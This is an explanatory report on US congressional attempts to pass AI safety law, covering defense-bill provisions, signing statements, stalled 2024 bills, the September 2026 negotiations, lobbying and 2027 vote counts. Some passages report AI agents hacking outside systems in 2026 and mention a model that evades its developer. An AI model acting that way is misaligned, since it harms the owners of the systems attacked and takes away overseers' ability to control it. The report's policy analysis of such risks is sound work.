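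The fiscal 2025 act's statement of policy on AI and nuclear weapons would become a binding prohibition. The Pentagon could not use AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representatives Lieu, Beyer and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, had sought this ban since 2023. AI could still analyze the warning data that a president relies on when deciding whether to launch. It could also help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, would forbid.

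The committee was vaguer about domestic surveillance, the other use that Anthropic had refused to allow. Schiff, Kelly and Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, had each introduced a bill on military AI, and the Arms Control Association found the committee's protections less specific than those in their bills. A general promise to respect privacy would leave the Pentagon's lawyers to decide whether an AI system may search commercial records of Americans' movements.

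The Senate text also assigns the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work as intended, but the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds. Like CAISI, the office would need enough testers to carry out a legal duty to test.

### Signing statements and waivers

A president can sign a defense bill and still refuse to follow parts of it. He often announces this in a signing statement, which may call a provision unconstitutional or say he will treat it as advice. When Trump signed the fiscal 2019 bill, he objected to dozens of provisions, including one against recognizing Russian control of Crimea.

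The fiscal 2014 act required Barack Obama to notify Congress 30 days before moving a prisoner out of Guantánamo Bay. His signing statement claimed that the rule could be unconstitutional in some circumstances. Five months later he went further and sent five Taliban prisoners to Qatar in exchange for an American soldier, without giving the notice. The Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had broken a similar notice rule in a spending law, as well as the Antideficiency Act, but by then the exchange was over. The notice rule in AI OVERWATCH has the same weakness, because if a president ignored it, Congress couldn't bring back chips already sent to China.

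A president would find it harder to ignore a ban on export licenses than limits on military AI, because a company has to act on the license. Nvidia's lawyers would hesitate to approve shipments of Blackwell chips under a license that a statute expressly forbade, knowing that the next administration might investigate. Limits on military AI have no such outside check, since the Pentagon would interpret the rules itself, often in secret, and few people could show the injury needed to sue.

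Congress often lets officials waive the rules it writes, as it did in the DeepSeek ban. Waivers make a bill easier to pass and allow for cases nobody foresaw, such as a researcher who needs to study a Chinese model. But a rule that an official can waive by signing a form is weak unless each waiver expires and the official has to explain it to Congress.

Some limits in defense bills have lasted. In the fiscal 1999 act, Congress moved control of satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the stricter State Department, after worries that American companies were helping China. The State Department kept that control until Congress loosened the law in the fiscal 2013 act. By then American satellite makers were complaining that they had lost customers to European rivals, the kind of harm Nvidia predicts from chip controls.

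### What the route favors

The annual defense bill can include legislation on other subjects. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also contains a State Department bill, a water projects bill and the Fix Our Forests Act, and a frontier AI safety bill would fit there as well as a forestry bill does. Critics say the defense bill favors the interests of the Armed Services committees, and most of its AI provisions do concern the Pentagon. Many are minor, such as a fiscal 2027 pilot program on data security software for AI systems.

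The complaint about secrecy is stronger. Members get a few days to read an enormous bill they can't amend, so a flaw in a new AI rule could easily go unnoticed. Lobbyists can also use the process to help AI companies. Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the fiscal 2027 bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Such an exemption could let developers cooperate on safety without risking a cartel lawsuit, but a loosely written one might also let them fix prices. Members would normally want a hearing on a change like that.

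The president can also use the bill to make his policies harder for a successor to undo. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA* summary says the bill advances "dozens of his executive orders".

The defense bill is still a better vehicle than most because it gives a popular measure a deadline and some protection from a veto, but the committees in charge must still agree. After months of work and lopsided committee votes, the chip bills still needed Scott's approval in the final week. A frontier safety law would need approval from the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Its supporters' next chance is the fiscal 2028 bill, which Democratic chairs will start writing in 2027 and Congress will probably finish that December.

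## Can Congress pass an AI safety law?

Congress has been trying to write AI rules since 2023, first with a Democratic Senate and then with a Republican one. It has passed some narrow AI laws, but none requires frontier developers to test their models or report dangerous ones.

### The 118th Congress ran out of time

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader in 2023, wanted senators to learn about AI before they wrote bills. He and three colleagues, Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, held nine closed forums between September and December of that year. At the first, Schumer asked guests including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, and they all raised their hands.

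The four senators published a roadmap in May 2024. Its most definite proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI research. On safety, the senators mostly asked committees to consider questions, such as when the government should require tests before a model's release. The roadmap contained no bill text, and the committees had less than eight months, interrupted by an election, before that Congress ended.

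The Senate Commerce Committee moved fairly quickly, approving a batch of AI bills on 31 July. In September, MIT Technology Review found more than 120 AI bills pending in Congress, using the Brennan Center for Justice's tracker. The table shows what happened to the most relevant proposals.

| Proposal | What it would have done | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (Thune, Klobuchar) | Make companies assess the risks of AI used in sensitive decisions | Approved by Senate Commerce, no floor vote |
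| Future of AI Innovation Act (Cantwell, Young and others) | Write the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, into law | Approved by Senate Commerce, no floor vote |
| VET AI Act (Hickenlooper, Capito) | Have NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside AI auditors | Approved by Senate Commerce, no floor vote |
| House task force report (Obernolte, Lieu) | Give Congress 89 recommendations | Published on 17 December 2024 |
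| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (Romney and others) | Have a new Commerce Department office review frontier models before release | Introduced on 19 December 2024, no hearing |

The Thune–Klobuchar bill covered AI that helps decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan, with stricter duties for uses such as running critical infrastructure. Frontier models were not its main focus. The bill Thune and Klobuchar negotiated in 2026 concerned catastrophic risk, so the committee vote on the earlier bill is weak evidence of support for the later one.

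Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, led the effort that most resembled the bills of 2026. In April 2024, he and Senators Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework for preventing AI from helping with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. They turned it into a bill, with Senator Maggie Hassan as a fifth sponsor, two weeks before the 118th Congress ended. Romney was retiring, so he could not reintroduce it.

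The House task force, with 12 members from each party, also finished too late for its own Congress to act. It advised Congress to regulate AI gradually and mostly through existing agencies. That was easier for both parties to accept than a new regulator, but it postponed the hardest questions about frontier models.

### The law that did pass

The 119th Congress's clearest success on AI is the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fake ones made with AI. Websites must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty.

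Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who later negotiated over frontier safety, sponsored the bill. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but the House did not act before the Congress ended. After Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced it, the Senate passed it without objection and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2.

Cruz and Klobuchar had several advantages they would not have on frontier safety. Teenage victims of fake images, all girls, told Congress their stories, the first lady campaigned for the bill, and large technology companies supported it. The law also does not tell developers how to build or test their models. It shows that Congress can pass a popular AI bill the president wants, but it is weak evidence of what Congress would do with one he opposes.

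Neither chamber has voted on any of the main frontier safety bills. The AI provisions in the annual defense bills mostly concern the Pentagon or China.

### The push of September 2026

In early September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human survival. AI agents had hacked outside systems that summer. *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Thune to discuss AI safety before issuing his own public warning.

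*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating a draft that included a duty of care and an override of some state laws. The bill would let companies go to federal court if the government blocked a model, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). But the senators were still discussing how much power the government should have, and the House had only one week of work scheduled before the election.

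On Monday, 14 September, Trump posted that AI needed no guardrail except a strong president. Thune told reporters the same day that "Congress has a job to do" and that guardrails for frontier models made sense to him, though he wanted a "light touch". Speaker Mike Johnson also said that "we may need to do something". Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) noted in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* that most of the alarm in Congress was still among Democrats. Hakeem Jeffries, the House minority leader, wanted to slow AI development to avoid a catastrophe.

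Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal then demanded a vote on their bill for a testing program in the Energy Department. In a letter to congressional leaders, they wrote that the hacking incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do, and that industry-led testing was not enough. Solender (2026) published the letter on 15 September in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The leaders did not schedule a vote.

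Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass a narrower bill, for an AI off switch, by unanimous consent, which avoids a vote but lets a single senator block the bill. Companies, not the government, would control the switch. Kennedy thought a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the election and unlikely afterward, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

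#### The reasons leaders gave

Johnson's main reasons were competition with China and the companies' ability to police themselves. He also questioned whether Congress knew enough, telling reporters that it was "not the expert on this subject" because its members did not work in the laboratories. He had said on a podcast that he had never used an AI chatbot. Lack of expertise is a reason to hire or consult experts, and Congress already regulates medicines and nuclear reactors that few of its members could design.

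Senate Republicans talked more about time and votes. Roll Call reported that John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, cited the short work period and other priorities, and saw no AI proposal ready for a vote. Cruz said his committee was working toward a markup but needed bipartisan agreement. Even Jay Obernolte, the lead Republican on the FRONTIER Act, doubted that keeping the House in session for more of September would produce a law.

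By 29 September the talks had stopped. Cruz said the committee could not mark up a bill until the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress, and that he was "frustrated by that" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The six companies signed the White House accord the same day, which Republicans who preferred voluntary action could cite in support.

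### Testing the explanations

#### Disagreement over the bill

Kight reported that Thune named two obstacles to agreement with Democrats. Thune's draft let companies choose whether to have a model tested before release, while Democrats wanted to require testing. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce, also wanted to let the Commerce Department write AI rules, which Thune worried would give the executive branch too much power.

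Thune's concern about executive power is reasonable after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, but rules that only Congress can change would soon be outdated. As a compromise, the department could write the technical standards for tests, while Congress decides which models must be tested and what happens if a model fails.

#### Committee rivalry

Cantwell was outside the main negotiations, although her committee would have to approve the bill. In October she proposed her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Rival bills would give the work to different departments. Hawley and Blumenthal chose Energy, Ted Lieu chose Homeland Security, and Obernolte and Lori Trahan chose Commerce. Each choice would give some committees more influence than others.

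Rivalry does not fully explain why AI bills stall. In July 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved several overlapping AI bills on one day, but the full Senate did not vote on them. Cantwell is in line to chair the committee in January, and her two demands will then probably become the starting point for a Senate bill.

#### Preemption

The dispute over state laws led the Senate to vote 99 to 1 to remove the 2025 moratorium, and it deprived Obernolte and Trahan's June draft of much of its Democratic support. It was less important in the failures of 2024, when the Senate's main AI bills had other purposes.

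The dispute was also part of the September talks. Cantwell opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, according to Roll Call. That leaves some room to trade a stronger standard for preemption, at least in the Senate, though Trahan has already given up on such a trade in the House.

#### Leadership priorities

Schumer controlled the Senate floor for five months after the July 2024 committee votes and spent much of that time confirming judges. In 2026, Johnson let the House leave for six weeks without acting on AI safety. Republican senators had a policy lunch the day after Trump's posts, and several said they had not discussed AI regulation in depth.

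The House was still due to vote that week on another AI issue, a bill to keep data centers from raising households' electricity costs. Kight and colleagues say Republicans were eager to show voters they could prevent such increases. Members could explain higher electricity costs much more easily than a model that evades its developer.

The best single explanation for the delay is probably that leaders gave the law low priority, because that fits both Congresses. But leaders also avoid giving floor time to bills that seem likely to fail, so disagreements over testing and rulemaking caused some of the delay. A leader who badly wanted a law would have started resolving those disagreements earlier.

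#### Lobbying and election money

AI companies' lobbying has grown quickly. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Each spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million that year, though much of its lobbying concerned other subjects.

Much larger sums went into elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants one national AI rule instead of many state ones. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Brad Carson, who heads ARI, helped found Public First Action.

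This money may have made some members cautious, since a candidate can lose a primary to well-funded attack ads. But it is hard to connect the money to a particular failed bill. The frontier developers spent little on lobbying when the 2024 bills died, and by 2026 AI companies were funding both sides of the debate. Lobbying more clearly affected the details of bills, as when Nvidia helped keep chip controls out of the 2025 defense bill.

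#### Trump's opposition

Joe Biden supported AI safety rules, and the bills of 2023 and 2024 failed while he was president, so Trump's opposition cannot fully explain why Congress has not passed an AI safety law. His opposition matters more for the 119th Congress, because Republican leaders had little reason to divide their party over a bill Trump might veto.

Thune kept negotiating even after Trump called the danger a hoax. He had talked to Trump privately and thought the president was "not really dug in". According to Thune, Trump was mostly reacting to public panic and preferred to let companies find ways to secure their own systems. Cruz blamed the September standstill on the lack of a bipartisan agreement. Cruz would have had less reason to wait for one if Trump had been pressing Republicans to act.

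### What polls can and cannot predict

A Quinnipiac poll found that 91 percent of Americans think the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74 percent do not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). "Guardrails" could mean anything from a voluntary test to a license, so the poll does not measure support for any particular bill.

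In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans. Republican voters therefore seem closer to Thune than to Trump on this. But Gallup's question did not mention losing to China, the risk that opponents usually stress.

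Polls are also a poor measure of how strongly voters will hold a senator to account. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a bill to expand the checks got only 54 votes in the Senate and failed. Voters who opposed it were more likely than supporters to choose a candidate based on that issue alone.

In 2022, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the Senate passed a narrower gun law within about a month, with 15 Republican votes. Solender cites that law as an example of a crisis bringing the parties together. An AI disaster could have a similar effect. The hacking incidents of 2026 led senators to start negotiations but not to complete them.

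### The votes in 2027

Democrats reached 56 Senate seats when they won Alaska, according to Outside the Beltway's *Democrats Win 56 Senate Seats* (2026). That will be their largest majority since Barack Obama's first two years as president, according to Political Wire's *Republicans’ Senate Comeback Could Get Even Harder* (2026), written while two races were still undecided. The table includes the independents who sit with the Democrats and assumes that every member votes. The House figures are ranges because two races were still open on 4 December.

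| | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats | 56 | 260 to 262 |
| Republican seats | 44 | 173 to 175 |
| Votes needed to pass a bill | 60 to end debate, then a majority | 218 |
| Republicans needed to pass it | 4 | None |
| Votes needed to override a veto | 67 | 290 |
| Republicans needed to override | 11 | 28 to 30 |

House Democrats could pass a bill even if more than 40 of their members opposed it. In the Senate, a bill's supporters would need four Republicans to end debate if every Democrat joined them, and one more for each Democrat who didn't. If five Democratic senators rejected a bill because it overrode state laws, its supporters would need nine Republicans.

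That could easily happen, because Democrats disagree among themselves. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one group willing to compromise with Republicans and another that wants sweeping regulation. The second group has less reason to compromise now that the party has won. In a November letter to the candidates for majority leader, John Hickenlooper called the next two years an "audition" before the 2028 presidential election and asked for a plan to regulate AI from the first day. Democrats may have to choose between a modest law they can present to voters and a stronger bill they can blame Republicans for blocking.

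#### Finding four Republicans

Supporters could start with five Republican senators who have sponsored bills on some part of AI safety and whose terms last until at least January 2029. Hawley wants government testing, Kennedy wants off switches, and Young wants to write CAISI into law. Chuck Grassley wants to protect whistleblowers, and Jerry Moran cosponsored Romney's bill.

These senators do not all want the same law. Kennedy supports an off switch that the companies would control, which does not mean he would let the commerce secretary use one. A bill with a testing program, whistleblower protection and a permanent CAISI might attract four of them. All but Hawley and perhaps Moran would be less likely to support a licensing system like the one in Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Thune might bring more votes if Democrats accepted a narrow version of the Commerce Department's rulemaking power.

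#### Finding enough votes to override Trump

Overriding a veto would take the votes of a quarter of Republican senators and about a sixth of House Republicans. The FRONTIER Act began with three House Republican sponsors. Another House Republican helped write the SAFE AI Act, and a fifth helped write the AI Kill Switch Act. That makes five of the 28 to 30 House Republicans needed, or fewer if some of them have left office.

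Republicans have sometimes defied Trump in larger numbers. In January 2026 the House tried and failed to override his vetoes of two minor bills, one on a Colorado water pipeline and one on land for a Florida tribe. Both bills had passed Congress without a recorded vote. Thirty-five Republicans voted to override the first veto and 24 the second. In the new House, 35 Republican votes would be enough to override a veto, but 24 would not.

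These votes are encouraging for Democrats in one way, because they will need far fewer Republican votes in the new House than in the old one. But many Republicans abandoned bills they had let pass easily a few months before. An AI law would matter much more to Trump than a water pipeline, so he would probably work harder to keep Republicans with him, though some of them may worry more about their elections in 2028.

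#### What Trump might sign

Trump said in early November that he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed to be managed carefully, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

The two remarks are compatible if he means that he would accept light rules. He would probably sign a law making CAISI permanent, since his administration has asked for more money and staff for it. It is less certain that he would sign a law requiring a test with a short deadline. He might do so if the law also overrode state laws, but several Democratic senators would then probably vote no.

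The president's response to the FRONTIER Act is harder to predict. The bill would give his commerce secretary a new power to halt models and give companies the uniform national rule he wants, but it would also limit how he could stop a model himself. He might object to that limit more than to the audits, because he has said he should have sole authority to regulate AI.

The president would be more likely to veto the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act or Trahan's November revision, all of which would add federal duties while leaving stronger state laws in force. Supporters can probably get these bills through the House and might persuade four Republican senators to back a softened version, but they don't currently have the votes to override a veto.
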